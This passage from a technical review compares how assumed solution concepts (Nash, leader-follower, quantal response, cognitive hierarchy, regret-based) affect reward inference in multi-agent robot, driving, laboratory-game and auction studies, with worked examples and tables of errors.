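| Open-loop Nash | 0.67 | 1 |
| Feedback Nash | 0.78 | 1 |
| Centralized control | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| One robot moves first in each step | leader 1.67, follower 0.78 | leader 2, follower 1 |

All four rows fit the demonstration exactly. The planner's weights are half the open-loop weights because it counts each distance twice, once per robot. The leader's weights are high because its follower offsets half of any slack within the same step.

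If two feedback players use the open-loop weights, the cart stops 1.08 meters from the mark instead of 1. With the planner's weights, it stops 2.2 meters away. Open-loop and feedback play look different only after something unexpected happens. For example, if the cart rolled back to 6 meters between pushes, robots that had committed in advance would still push 1 meter each, while robots that react would push 2.

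In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) assume open-loop play, partly because it is easier to compute. They argue that open-loop play suits agents who ignore what they will learn later, or who cannot learn it because their view is blocked, and that it can capture interaction if the agents keep replanning.

### Influence through another agent's reactions

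The two Nash readings of the cart are similar because both robots want the same thing and can pursue it directly. Such readings differ more when an agent can get what it wants only through another agent's reaction.

*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) tested such a case. A leading car's objective is to get a following car into a target lane, and the follower's is to line up with the leader and hold a set speed. The leader's true weights are 0 on its own lane position and 8 on the follower's distance from the target lane. The follower's weights are both 4. The demonstrations follow a feedback Nash equilibrium over 40 time steps. In one version the researchers recorded everything, and in another they hid all speeds and steps 11 to 19. They added Gaussian noise at ten levels from 0.004 to 0.04, with ten noisy copies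 at each level, in a game where the follower starts 1 unit from the target lane.

They ran two methods on the same recordings: their own, which assumes feedback Nash play, and an earlier version of the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues. They then solved the game under feedback play with each set of inferred weights and compared the resulting motion with the true motion. The weights from the feedback method produced motion closer to the true motion, including from starting positions that were not in the data. They plot these errors without giving the values, and they compare only motion, so the results do not show how far the inferred weights were from the true ones.

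This scenario is about as hard as possible for the open-loop assumption. An open-loop leader takes the follower's controls as fixed, so it plans as if it cannot influence the follower, and the weight of 8 has no effect on its behavior. Because the leader also starts in the target lane, an open-loop leader would drive straight on under any nonnegative weights, whereas a feedback leader has a reason to steer past the lane to draw the follower over sooner. The result is therefore weak evidence about two cars that only avoid each other.

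The two inferrers also use different optimization methods. In a version with a third car, the open-loop method ran into numerical problems, and the researchers added a small penalty on large weights. The feedback inferrer again did better.

Even when the assumed solution concept is right, the inferred weights can still be wrong. Li and colleagues prove that in some feedback games, weight vectors that are not multiples of each other produce the same motion from every starting point. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) describes all the cost weights that fit a given feedback equilibrium in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

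A single-agent inferrer has the same limitation as the open-loop one, because it also treats the other agent's path as fixed. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, compared such an inferrer with a multi-agent extension of the same algorithm. Both choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, so they differ in little besides their assumption about play. The demonstrators were simulated agents that acted independently and noisily, each with its own reward, as the multi-agent inferrer assumes. The researchers scored both the inferred weights and how well solving the game again with those weights predicted new demonstrations.

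How much the assumption mattered depended on the scenario:

- Two agents cross paths at an intersection, and the only unknown is how much they mind being close. The single-agent inferrer did almost as well as the multi-agent one.
- One agent is drawn to a second, and the second earns a reward when the first is near a certain spot. The single-agent inferrer learned nothing about that reward, because changing its weight did not change the probability it assigned to the data.
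- One agent can push another toward a goal by approaching it. With the rewards from the single-agent inferrer, the agent that should push stood still.

### Coordinated deviations and the size of rewards

An earlier version of the study tests a cooperative mismatch with unusually few confounds. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, gave two agents the same reward,

r = −α₁(x₁² + x₂²) − α₂(u₁² + u₂²) − α₃(u₁ + u₂)²,

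with true weights 0.2, 1 and 3. The last term favors moves that cancel each other out. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 14 steps in which one noisy controller chose both actions together, and 2,000 in which the agents chose independently.

The average actions were practically identical, but the spread around them differed. Under central control, the two agents' deviations had a correlation of −0.7, compared with −0.1 for independent agents, and the variance was 1.9 times as large because one agent can stray further if the other offsets it. For two jointly drawn actions with correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 2 here.

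The inferrer that assumes independent play recovered reward weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 from the independent agents, and 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6 from the centrally controlled ones. Under the independent model, the larger spread in the centrally controlled agents' behavior implies weaker preferences, so the inferred weights were roughly halved. Their proportions hardly changed, so a reward error that ignores scale would be small, and the average motion would stay the same. With the halved weights, the independent model roughly reproduces each agent's spread but not the tendency of the agents' deviations to cancel.

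The opposite mistake, assuming a planner when the agents act independently, might also distort the proportions. A planner with a large α₃ would make the deviations cancel. An observer who expects this but finds almost no correlation between the deviations has reason to conclude that α₃ is small. The study does not report this test.

The paper reports a single-agent test on independent agents with different rewards. The multi-agent inferrer recovered all six weights to the reported precision, and the table shows approximate results for the single-agent inferrer.

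| | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, true | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent 1, single-agent inferrer | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| Agent 2, true | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Agent 2, single-agent inferrer | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.05 |

The estimates range from 61 to 78 percent of the true values, so multiplying them all by the same factor would not correct them. They are probably low because this inferrer assumes each agent knew the other's exact path in advance, so an agent that fails to offset its partner's random deviations looks careless.

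### Balancing a ball under three assumptions

The ball-and-beam experiment that Bergerson describes in her review comes from Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two simulated players apply torque to the same beam to bring a ball to its center. Each player's cost has weights on the ball's position and speed, the beam's tilt and its rate of change, and the player's own torque. The researchers built inferrers for cooperative, open-loop Nash and feedback Nash play, and gave each one only demonstrations from its own solution concept. They reported the weights and scored the motion. Part of their results for the first two concepts:

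| | Player 1, position | Player 1, tilt | Player 2, position | Player 2, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 20 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cooperative | 10.12 | 0.60 | 10.12 | 0.60 |
| Open-loop Nash | 19.70 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 9.97 |

The cooperative inferrer gave both players nearly the same weights, because a planner's behavior depends only on the players' summed cost and the maximum-entropy rule favors neither player. The inferred position weights sum to 20.2, close to the true 21, but the tilt weights sum to 1.2 when the true sum is 11, although Inga and colleagues write that the sum resembles the true one. The predicted motion was still off by no more than 1 percent of its largest true value, so the tilt weight evidently had little influence on these movements. In a linear version of the task, the feedback inferrer returned a negative tilt weight for player 1 (−0.375 instead of 1) and still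 predicted the ball and beam's motion to within 1.3 percent.

The methods differed more when the recordings were noisy. When the signal was only about 32 times as strong as the noise, the largest error in the predicted torques was 1.6 percent for the cooperative inferrer, 61 percent for the open-loop one and about 100 percent for the feedback one. The researchers observe that noise causes more error when a method makes more separate estimates. The cooperative inferrer estimates one shared cost, while the Nash inferrers estimate one for each player. The feedback inferrer must also first estimate the players' control rules from the same noisy recordings.

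### Agents who misjudge one another

The Nash methods above assume that the agents know one another's costs, even though the observer does not. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each agent knows its own objective and estimates the others'. Each agent computes a Nash equilibrium of the game it believes it is in, then plays its own strategy from that equilibrium.

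For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they bound the error of an inferrer that wrongly assumes mutual knowledge. The bound depends on the difference between the equations for the equilibrium each agent imagines and those for the true game. For each agent, they multiply the largest effect of this difference by the size of the solution the agent computed, then divide by a measure of how firmly the true game's equations determine their solution. The squared prediction error of the best mutual-knowledge fit, summed over agents and time steps, is at most the sum of the squares of these numbers. The error is therefore small when the agents' guesses are nearly right, unless the equilibrium is very sensitive to small changes in the costs.

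Khan and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which they link to how much the imagined games differ. But differing beliefs do not always cause a misfit. Suppose the cart is 4 meters from the mark and each robot pushes once. Both have b = 1, but each believes the other has b = 2. Each expects its partner to push 2 meters and so pushes only 1 meter, which leaves the cart 2 meters from the mark. An observer who assumes mutual knowledge infers b = 1/2 for both robots and reproduces the pushes exactly. Khan and colleagues derive the bound by comparing complete solutions of the imagined games, but the observer has to match only the part of each solution that the agent carries out.

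In noise-free simulations of a three-step game, an inference method that also estimates the agents' beliefs fit their motion much better than one that does not when those beliefs differed strongly. The method has twice as many weights to adjust, so its best fit can never be worse.

The main experiment simulated a lane change on a 4-meter-wide road. Two cars had the same target lane, centered 1 meter from the road's edge. One was already there, and the other started 3.2 meters from that edge. They had to stay at least 2 meters apart, and each planned 1.5 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.3 seconds. Across 64 simulations of 15 seconds, the researchers varied each car's estimate of the other's target position from 0.5 to 4 meters. With correct estimates, the lane change succeeded. Moderate errors sometimes led to aggressive maneuvers or a temporary standoff, and large errors often led to deadlock.

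The researchers then ran both inferrers on a case in which the cars first blocked each other and later resolved the standoff, this time examining the estimated objectives and beliefs. The position data had a noise of 0.1 meters. Both inferrers initially placed the cars' targets near their starting guess of 2 meters, the center of the road, but eventually found the true target of 1 meter. Assuming mutual knowledge therefore did not prevent the inferrer from recovering the objectives, but it could not explain the standoff. Once the maneuver began, the inferrer without this assumption correctly identified what the lane-changing car had believed about its neighbor. It recovered the neighbor's belief only partly, because that belief no longer affected the cars' behavior after they separated.

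### Who moves first in real traffic

Instead of Nash play, many driving models assume that a leader commits to a maneuver and a follower responds. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends choosing between the two assumptions based on whether the drivers negotiate simultaneously or commit in sequence.

Some systems have inferred rewards under one assumption and predicted behavior under another. Muench and colleagues point to two driving studies from 2018 and 2019 that inferred rewards from real data with a single-agent method, then used them in leader-follower games. In the cart example, an observer who treats the follower's push as fixed infers b = 1 for the leader, although the leader-follower assumption gives b = 2. If the observer then uses b = 1 to solve the second step again as a leader-follower game, starting from 3 meters, they predict that the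 leader pushes 0.6 meters instead of 1.

*Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured the timing of 11,879 interactions in six sets of recorded traffic. Depending on the data set and the type of interaction, both vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34 to 59 percent of cases, and one after the other in 34 to 55 percent. When they acted in sequence, the order was stable in at least 80 percent of cases. Reward inference that always assumes simultaneous moves, or always assumes a leader, may therefore be a poor fit for a large share of real encounters.

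Timing alone cannot settle which share. In only about 41 percent of the cases where the researchers could check for a response, the second vehicle reacted after the first had changed its speed. In the rest, it had already begun to adjust. The researchers did not infer rewards, and they caution that timing does not show what drivers know or which strategies they follow. For instance, two drivers in a feedback Nash equilibrium could also start braking half a second apart if one has less reason to slow down early.

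## Human players whose true payoffs are known

Researchers can't use recorded traffic to check whether an inferred reward is correct, because nobody knows what the drivers wanted. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by paying participants according to payoffs the experimenter sets. The experimenter records the play, hides some of the payoffs from the inferrer, and compares the estimates with the true figures. This works as long as participants care about little besides the money. For example, someone who enjoys winning an auction for its own sake has a different reward from the one the experimenter assigned.

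### A value hidden inside the payoffs

In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2022) had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, play 24 symmetric two-player games with three actions per player. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 100. Participants saw each game only once, played against the previous participant's choices, and earned $1.50 plus 2 cents per point. *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents* (Chui, 2023) describes the same experiment in more detail and reports that 185 people took part in the main version.

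The inferrer had to find the value v* that all players supposedly place on one unit of some good. The researchers worried that participants might not believe a value they read on the screen, or might make mistakes in arithmetic. They therefore showed participants only the total payoffs, and split each total into goods and money afterwards. For a payoff u, they drew a random quantity x of the good, between zero and the game's largest payoff divided by v*, and chose a payment p such that

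u = v*x + p.

With v* = 5, for example, a payoff of 60 could be split into x = 8 units of the good and a payment of p = 20. The inferrer is given x, p and the participants' choices. Under an estimate of v = 10, the same outcome would be worth 100. The researchers made 25 random splits for each of five values of v*, from 5 to 80, all using the same recorded choices. Their confidence intervals for the errors therefore mostly reflect random variation in the splits rather than differences between participants.

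The payments are there to fix the scale of λ. For two actions A and B, the logit equation becomes

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = λ[v(x_A − x_B) + (p_A − p_B)],

where x and p are averages over the opponent's choices. Suppose people choose an action about 2.7 times as often as another when it pays 20 more and offers the same quantity of the good. The logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so 20λ = 1 and λ = 0.05. If two extra units of the good have the same effect, then 2λv = 1 and v = 10. Without payments, the choices reveal only the product λv. When the researchers removed the payments, their best model gave average estimates of about 54 for a true value of 5 and about 44 for a true value of 20.

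### Equilibrium, noise and levels of reasoning

Exact Nash play is hard to fit to human data because a single mistaken choice gives the data set a probability of zero. Chui and colleagues approximated it by logit play with λ = 100, after finding that higher values did not change the results. To simulate real participants, they used λ = 0.05, the value in the example above. At λ = 100, an action worth a fifth of a point more than another is nearly 500 million times as likely to be chosen, so the best-fitting v is in effect the one under which the participants' choices lost them the fewest points in total.

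The quantal response equilibrium inferrer estimated λ along with v. Like the Nash inferrer, it assumed that participants responded to the frequencies with which the others actually chose each action, so its calculation was the same as that of a single-agent inferrer with logit choice. Solving for the equilibrium instead made little difference. At v* = 80, the average estimate of v was 79.2 with the solved equilibrium and 78.3 with the observed frequencies.

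Under the third assumption, a cognitive hierarchy, players can mispredict one another. Level-0 players don't think about the others. Level-1 players respond to level 0, level-2 players respond to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and level-3 players, the highest level here, respond to a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. All these responses include logit noise. A Poisson distribution determines the share of players at each level.

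Most earlier studies assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Chui and colleagues also tried a model that mixes uniform choice with four simple rules. These rules favor the action with the highest best-case payoff, the highest worst-case payoff, the highest possible total for both players, or the smallest possible gap between them. Someone following such a rule ignores what the opponent is likely to do but still reacts to the payoffs, so their choices reveal something about v. Someone inferring v under an equilibrium assumption would misinterpret a player who picks the row with the largest payoff, because they would look for a value of v that makes that row the best response.

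The researchers could also add either kind of non-strategic player to an equilibrium model. A fraction β of players then follows the rules or chooses at random, and the rest respond to everyone. The table gives the relative error |v̂ − v*|/v*, where v̂ is the estimate. The last column gives the relative error in predicted welfare, the average payoff per game. For this test, the researchers fitted each model to 12 games and predicted the welfare in the other 12.

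| Assumption | v* = 5 | v* = 20 | v* = 80 | Welfare, v* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 10.41 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 16.81 |
| Quantal response | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Quantal response, plus random players | 8.27 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 12.96 |
| Quantal response, plus four rules | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 1.93 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 5.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, four rules | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
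| Four rules only | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

An error of 10.41 means the Nash estimate missed a true value of 5 by about 52 on average, so guessing zero would have been much more accurate. The welfare errors mostly follow from the value errors, since an inferrer that overestimates v also overestimates what players earn.

### Errors that should not depend on v*

The Nash row is strange because an estimate that truly maximizes the likelihood should have about the same relative error whether the true value is 5 or 80. If an inferrer guesses r times the true value v*, an outcome worth u looks worth u + (r − 1)v*x. The researchers drew x so that v*x lies between zero and the game's largest payoff, whatever v* is. Recovering a value of 5 is therefore the same problem as recovering a value of 80, apart from the units.

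Plain quantal response behaves this way, as do all the models with the four rules. The Nash error instead falls by a factor of about 50, from 10.41 at v* = 5 to 0.20 at v* = 80. The Nash assumption can't explain this fall, so the likely cause is the numerical search for the best-fitting value. Elsewhere in the study, the same search often returned values that fit simulated data worse than the true value did. This happened with an older version of the four rules, under which the likelihood jumps as v changes. The error at v* = 80 is therefore probably a better guide than the one at v* = 5 to how much error assuming Nash play causes, although the search may have affected it too.

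Random players seem to have caused a similar problem. A model with β = 0 is plain quantal response, so adding random players can't make the best fit worse, but it can make the estimate of v worse. Chui and colleagues point out that uniform choice ignores payoffs, so behavior attributed to random players carries no information about v. The model can also now explain the same mistakes with either a low λ or many random players alongside strategic ones with a high λ. In the second case, the strategic players optimize almost exactly, and the errors in the table do resemble the Nash errors. If β approaches 1, the likelihood hardly depends on v, so it provides almost no guidance for the search.

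The assumption doesn't always do harm, however. In another version of the experiment, 179 people played the same kind of random games in a fixed order, and the errors with and without random players were practically identical, at 0.13 for v* = 5 and 0.09 for v* = 80.

A further comparison separates the effect of the solution concept from the effect of the model of non-strategic players. It measures the share of estimates within 10 percent of the true value across all 125 splits.

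| | No non-strategic players | Random players | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 12% | 10% | 69% |
| Quantal response | 50% | 33% | 70% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | – | 52% | 84% |
| No strategic players | – | – | 45% |

Quantal response looks far better than Nash when the models omit non-strategic players, but the two recover v about as often once both include the four rules for non-strategic play. Chui and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of strategic model matters less than a good model of non-strategic play. Consistent with this, the models fitted to pooled data attribute between 42 and 79 percent of play to non-strategic players when the rest follow quantal response. *ElementaryNet* (2025) takes the modeling of such players further, using a non-strategic neural network to predict human behavior in games.

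### The treatment in which no model stood out

The researchers also selected games in which players at each level of reasoning would behave differently from those one level below, hoping to make it easier to identify how each person reasoned. When 181 participants played these games in random order, the advantage of the four rules disappeared. The cognitive hierarchy had errors between 0.12 and 0.18 with the four rules and between 0.10 and 0.19 with random level-0 players. Plain quantal response had errors between 0.18 and 0.30.

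Chui and colleagues wrote that their additional treatments left the qualitative results unchanged. The thesis says more cautiously that no model differed significantly from the others in this treatment. That is nearly right, but at v* = 5 quantal response did worse than the cognitive hierarchy by the study's own criterion of non-overlapping confidence intervals.

Chui suggests that the selection may have favored games that are poor for estimating values, and that the timing may have mattered, since the researchers collected these data several months after the rest. Sample size may matter too, because the usual ranking returned when Chui pooled these participants with 303 others who had played selected games in a fixed order.

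The thesis also derives a bound that shows which games are informative. If the observed choice frequencies are within a proportion ε of the true ones, the error in v from comparing actions A and B is at most

2ε / (λ|x_A − x_B|).

When two actions offer almost the same quantity of the good, a small sampling error in the frequencies causes a large error in v. Splits with larger differences in quantity did give the lower error in 63 to 88 percent of the comparisons.

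### Two hundred rounds of the same game

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) used data from people who could learn how others played, unlike participants who see each game only once. The data came from an earlier experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which groups of eight played one of 12 games for 200 rounds, with new pairings in each round. Each game had two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 22, and a single equilibrium, in which both players randomize. Noti hid one of the game's eight payoffs at a time and used six inference methods to estimate it from the other seven and the average action frequencies in each of 108 groups.

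This comes close to a controlled comparison of solution concepts, because every inferrer had the same demonstrations, known payoffs and allowed range of estimates. With only one unknown, equilibrium usually determines the answer, so selection rules can have little effect.

One group's data show how the estimates come apart. The row player gets x for Up and 9 for Down if the column player chooses Left, and 0 for Up and 10 for Down if the column player chooses Right. In this group, the column players chose Left 68 percent of the time, and the row players chose Up only 11 percent of the time. Under Nash play, mixing implies indifference:

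0.68x = 0.68 · 9 + 0.32 · 10, so x ≈ 13.7.

The Nash estimate ignores how rarely the row players chose Up, which under quantal response implies that Up had a lower expected payoff than the alternative. Noti's formula accounts for this by adding the negative term ln(0.11/0.89)/(0.68λ) to the Nash estimate. With λ = 1.05, the estimate falls to about 10.8, compared with a true payoff of 10.

Three of the other assumptions also come from behavioral economics:

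- In an action-sampling equilibrium, players best respond to a small sample of their opponents' past actions, here 12.
- In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare a sample of their own past payoffs from each action, here six per action.
- In an impulse-balance equilibrium, missed gains pull players toward each action equally strongly, and losses count double.

The sixth method, quantal regret, comes from Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*. Regret here is how much more a player could have earned by repeating the best single action in every round. The method computes the regret that each candidate payoff x would imply, then takes a weighted average:

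x̂ = Σ x · exp(−λ · regret(x)) / Σ exp(−λ · regret(x)).

For the group above, the result is about 10.2. The average shifts downward because the row players would have lost a lot by choosing Up so rarely if it had been worth much more than 13.7, but only a little if it had been worth less.

| Assumption | Root-mean-squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
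| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Every alternative beats Nash, and Noti found each of the four behavioral methods significantly more accurate than Nash. The ranking among the alternatives is less certain. Impulse balance was the only one whose error was significantly higher than quantal regret's, and quantal regret had fewer close hits than any of the behavioral methods. But the behavioral methods had the advantage that earlier researchers had chosen their parameters, including λ = 1.05 and the sample sizes, to fit these same games with the payoffs known, while quantal regret used a rule of thumb.

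Nisan and Noti also tested minimum regret, which uses the single payoff with the lowest regret as its estimate. In these 2×2 games that payoff is exactly the Nash estimate, yet they report errors of 3.25 for minimum regret and 3.41 for Nash, a statistically significant difference. The difference comes entirely from rounding. Their minimum-regret method considered only whole numbers, which happened to move estimates toward the true payoffs. With steps of 0.001, both errors were 3.413.

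The reward class could also change the ranking of the inferrers. Half of the games were constant-sum, so the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. When the inferrers used this fact and combined the data from both players, the error of minimum regret fell from 2.90 to 1.66 and that of Nash from 3.06 to 2.35. The error of quantal regret fell only from 2.33 to 1.94, so it lost its lead to minimum regret. Narrowing the set of possible rewards thus helped the Nash inferrer more than switching from Nash to quantal response did in the full data set.

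### Sealed bids and four models of bidders

In an auction experiment, the researcher assigns each bidder a value for the item and pays the winner the difference between that value and the price. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, used bids from a 1989 experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin with first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They fitted four models to these bids and compared the estimated values with the assigned ones.

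The first is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players who don't know one another's values. A bidder who raises their bid wins more often but earns less from each win. If G(b) is the share of bids below b, g(b) is the density of bids at b, and there are N bidders, the value that makes a bid b optimal is

v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1)g(b)).

With two bidders and bids spread evenly from 0 to 50, this gives v = 2b, so a bid of 30 implies a value of 60.

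The second model keeps the equilibrium but assumes that bidders dislike risk. People in these experiments tend to bid more than the risk-neutral equilibrium predicts, and fear of losing the auction is one explanation. If a bidder's utility from a profit z is z^θ, the second term of the formula is multiplied by θ. With θ = 0.5, the same bid of 30 implies a value of 45, a quarter less than under risk neutrality, even though the solution concept is the same.

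In the third model, bidders learn by estimating their chances of winning from the bids they have seen so far, so the inferrer has to reconstruct what each bidder knew at each moment. The fourth model is quantal response.

The 2003 study favored a version of the simplest of these, risk-neutral equilibrium, that let bidders differ systematically from one another. With this change, the estimated distribution of values came quite close to the true one. Bajari and Hortaçsu say they found the improvement by accident and that it isn't obvious why the bidders should differ, since the experimenters had treated them alike. Perhaps some enjoyed winning more than others. This approach requires many bids from each person, because the inferrer must estimate each person's bids separately. The comparison was later published in a journal as *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?* (Bajari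 and Hortaçsu, 2005).

Their result helps balance those from the 2×2 games, because Nash play did well here against two models of imperfect rationality. But the modification that helped allowed for differences between bidders, and the learning and quantal response models might also have done better with similar flexibility.

### Advertising auctions and the role of the prior

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016), 120 people in 24 groups of five played advertisers competing for five positions on a search page. Each group's auction ran once a second for 25 minutes, or 1,500 times, and bidders could change their bids whenever they liked. The researchers assigned the five bidders in each group values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click.

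Half of the groups played under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment rule and half under the generalized second-price (GSP) rule, which search engines commonly use. Under VCG, bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do, so the equilibrium-based estimate of a bidder's value is the average bid. GSP has no such dominant strategy and has several equilibria. One equilibrium method for GSP assumes that bidders reach the equilibrium that leads to VCG prices, and the other assumes that each bidder best responds to the distribution of the others' bids.

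The regret-based method picks the value under which the bidder would have the least regret. Minimizing regret is a weaker assumption than equilibrium play, because players in any Nash or correlated equilibrium also have no regret. The analyst also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the players reached.

Nisan and Noti first compared the methods on the second half of each session. Under VCG, the regret-based and equilibrium-based methods both had errors of 23.4 percent of the true value. Under GSP, the regret-based error was 25.5 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for best response and 30.6 percent for the VCG-like equilibrium. Only the difference from the VCG-like equilibrium was statistically significant.

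The error of 23.4 percent in the VCG auction can't come from choosing the wrong equilibrium, because a bidder there doesn't need to predict what others will do. Much of it came from bidders with low values, who kept bidding too much. Bidders with a value of 21 lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with a value of 45 lost less than 6 percent. The estimates were off by around 40 percent for the lowest value and around 13 percent for the highest. Nisan and Noti suggest that people with low values were frustrated at getting the worst positions and kept trying to win. They had assigned the values at random, so the cause can't be that weaker players happened to have low values.

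The later study applied quantal regret to the same auctions. The table gives the root-mean-squared error in coins and lists both equilibrium methods for GSP.

| | VCG, whole session | GSP, whole session | GSP, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73, 9.87 | 8.00, 7.96 |
| Minimum regret | 6.26 | 8.02 | 6.60 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 | 4.46 |

Quantal regret clearly has the lowest error. A baseline that guesses 33 coins for every bidder, without using any bids, would have an error of about 8.5. Over the whole session, both equilibrium methods for GSP do worse than this baseline, and minimum regret does only slightly better.

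The baseline also suggests that some of quantal regret's advantage comes from averaging over all values from 1 to 60, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the middle of the range, 30.5. The true average was 33, and all the methods tended to overestimate low values and underestimate the highest, so the pull usually helped. In the 2×2 games, quantal regret still did well when Nisan and Noti allowed a much wider range of payoffs, so the prior can't explain all of its advantage. But minimum and quantal regret differ both in the prior's influence and in whether they assume that people tolerate small regrets, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects.

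### Traders in continuous double auctions

In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post and revise offers at any time, and they trade as soon as a bid meets an ask. Computing an equilibrium is intractable, so *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models each buyer as a single decision maker facing a market. The data come from more than 9,000 classroom-style markets on the online platform MobLab, where the experimenters assigned every participant a value.

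Their method has three steps. First, they train a neural network on recorded bids and asks to imitate how people trade, without giving it the assigned values. Second, they place a learning agent among simulated traders that behave like this network, and train it to bid well for any value it might have. Third, they look for the values that make the real buyers' bids most likely under the agent's strategy. The method is a sophisticated single-agent inferrer, because the simulated traders react to the agent's bids but have no values of their own and don't optimize anything.

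The agent's attitude to risk is part of the assumption. It maximizes

U = −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γR)],

where R is its total reward. A positive γ means that it avoids risk, and a negative γ means that it seeks risk. For an even chance of winning 100 or nothing, U is about 25 at γ = 0.025 and about 75 at γ = −0.025.

Qian and Yu estimate γ along with the values. When they set it to 0.025, which treats buyers as cautious, the inferrer underestimated most buyers' values. Setting it to −0.025, which treats them as risk-seeking, gave more accurate results. They explain the difference with a buyer who bids 90. A cautious buyer bids close to their value to make sure of a trade, so if the inferrer assumes caution, it estimates that the item is worth about 100 to them. But a risk-seeking buyer might bid 90 for something worth 200, hoping for a bargain.

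The full method had a mean absolute error of 22.6. The best of the eight other methods, which looks for the value at which a bidder could not improve their strategy by a small change, had an error of 56.6. Others learn a direct mapping from bids to values, or only rule out bids that could never be sensible. None of the nine methods assumes a particular equilibrium among the traders. The results show that a detailed model of what individuals are trying to achieve can greatly improve the estimates, but they don't establish which solution concept is most accurate.

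The buyers' apparent taste for risk is also hard to reconcile with the overbidding in first-price auctions, which makes people look risk-averse. Risk attitudes may differ between the two settings, or the risk parameter may reflect other ways people depart from the model.

### First-time and experienced players

The assumptions in these studies require players to know different things. Regret and sampling models require a history, because a player can't sample 12 past actions in a game they have never seen. A cognitive hierarchy requires only the payoffs and some idea of how unsophisticated players behave, so it suits first-time play better. Quantal response is an awkward intermediate case because it assumes players know how often the others choose each action, which Mechanical Turk participants had no way to observe.

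As people gain experience, their behavior moves closer to what equilibrium methods assume, but doesn't fully match it. In the advertising auctions, regret fell during the session in every condition. Under GSP, using only data from the second half of the session reduced the errors of both equilibrium methods by nearly a fifth, but quantal regret remained more accurate than either. Under VCG, the equilibrium error didn't improve (6.51 coins, compared with 6.46 for the whole session). Bidders also changed their bids more and more often over the 25 minutes, even when they knew their own values and truthful bidding was optimal.

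The inference tasks in the one-shot and 200-round games were too different to establish whether Nash play is a worse assumption for beginners than for experienced players. At v* = 80, the Nash error in the one-shot games was twice that of quantal response, while in the 200-round games it was only about 21 percent larger. However, one inferrer estimated a value that affected every payoff in 24 games, and the other estimated a single payoff in a game it otherwise knew. The faulty search probably also worsened the one-shot Nash estimates, and adding rule-following players removed nearly all of their disadvantage.

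A better test would apply the same inference methods to the first and last rounds of the same games, and would include a cognitive hierarchy model, which Noti didn't try. The estimates from the 200-round games can't be used for this because they use frequencies averaged over all the rounds, which combine each player's early and late choices.

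## What happens when the recovered rewards are optimized again

Most of the laboratory studies evaluated the inferred payoffs directly. But people usually infer rewards to predict or produce behavior, and a reward that works well for one purpose can work badly for another.

The least demanding use of recovered rewards is to replay the same game with the same partners. Each agent optimizes its recovered reward while the others behave as they did in the demonstrations. In the policy test in the grid games, for example, B replanned while A kept its demonstrated policy. If the demonstrations always show the same joint action, the result depends only on whether each agent's demonstrated action earns more recovered reward than its alternatives while the others keep playing theirs.

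A researcher may instead solve the game again for all agents. The rewards for joint actions that nobody demonstrated then matter too, because they determine which other equilibria the game has. The crashes at the crossing happened this way.

An agent may also face new partners or new rules, as when Chui and colleagues predicted welfare in held-out games. The agent then needs to know how good its actions are against behavior the observer may never have seen. Because a new partner may randomize between actions, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

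### One single-agent problem per player

Fu and colleagues' method, IESAR, starts from the first use, since it infers each player's reward while holding the other players to their demonstrated behavior. In games with several states, it first estimates the other players' policies by behavior cloning. It never has to compute an equilibrium, of which the game may have several.

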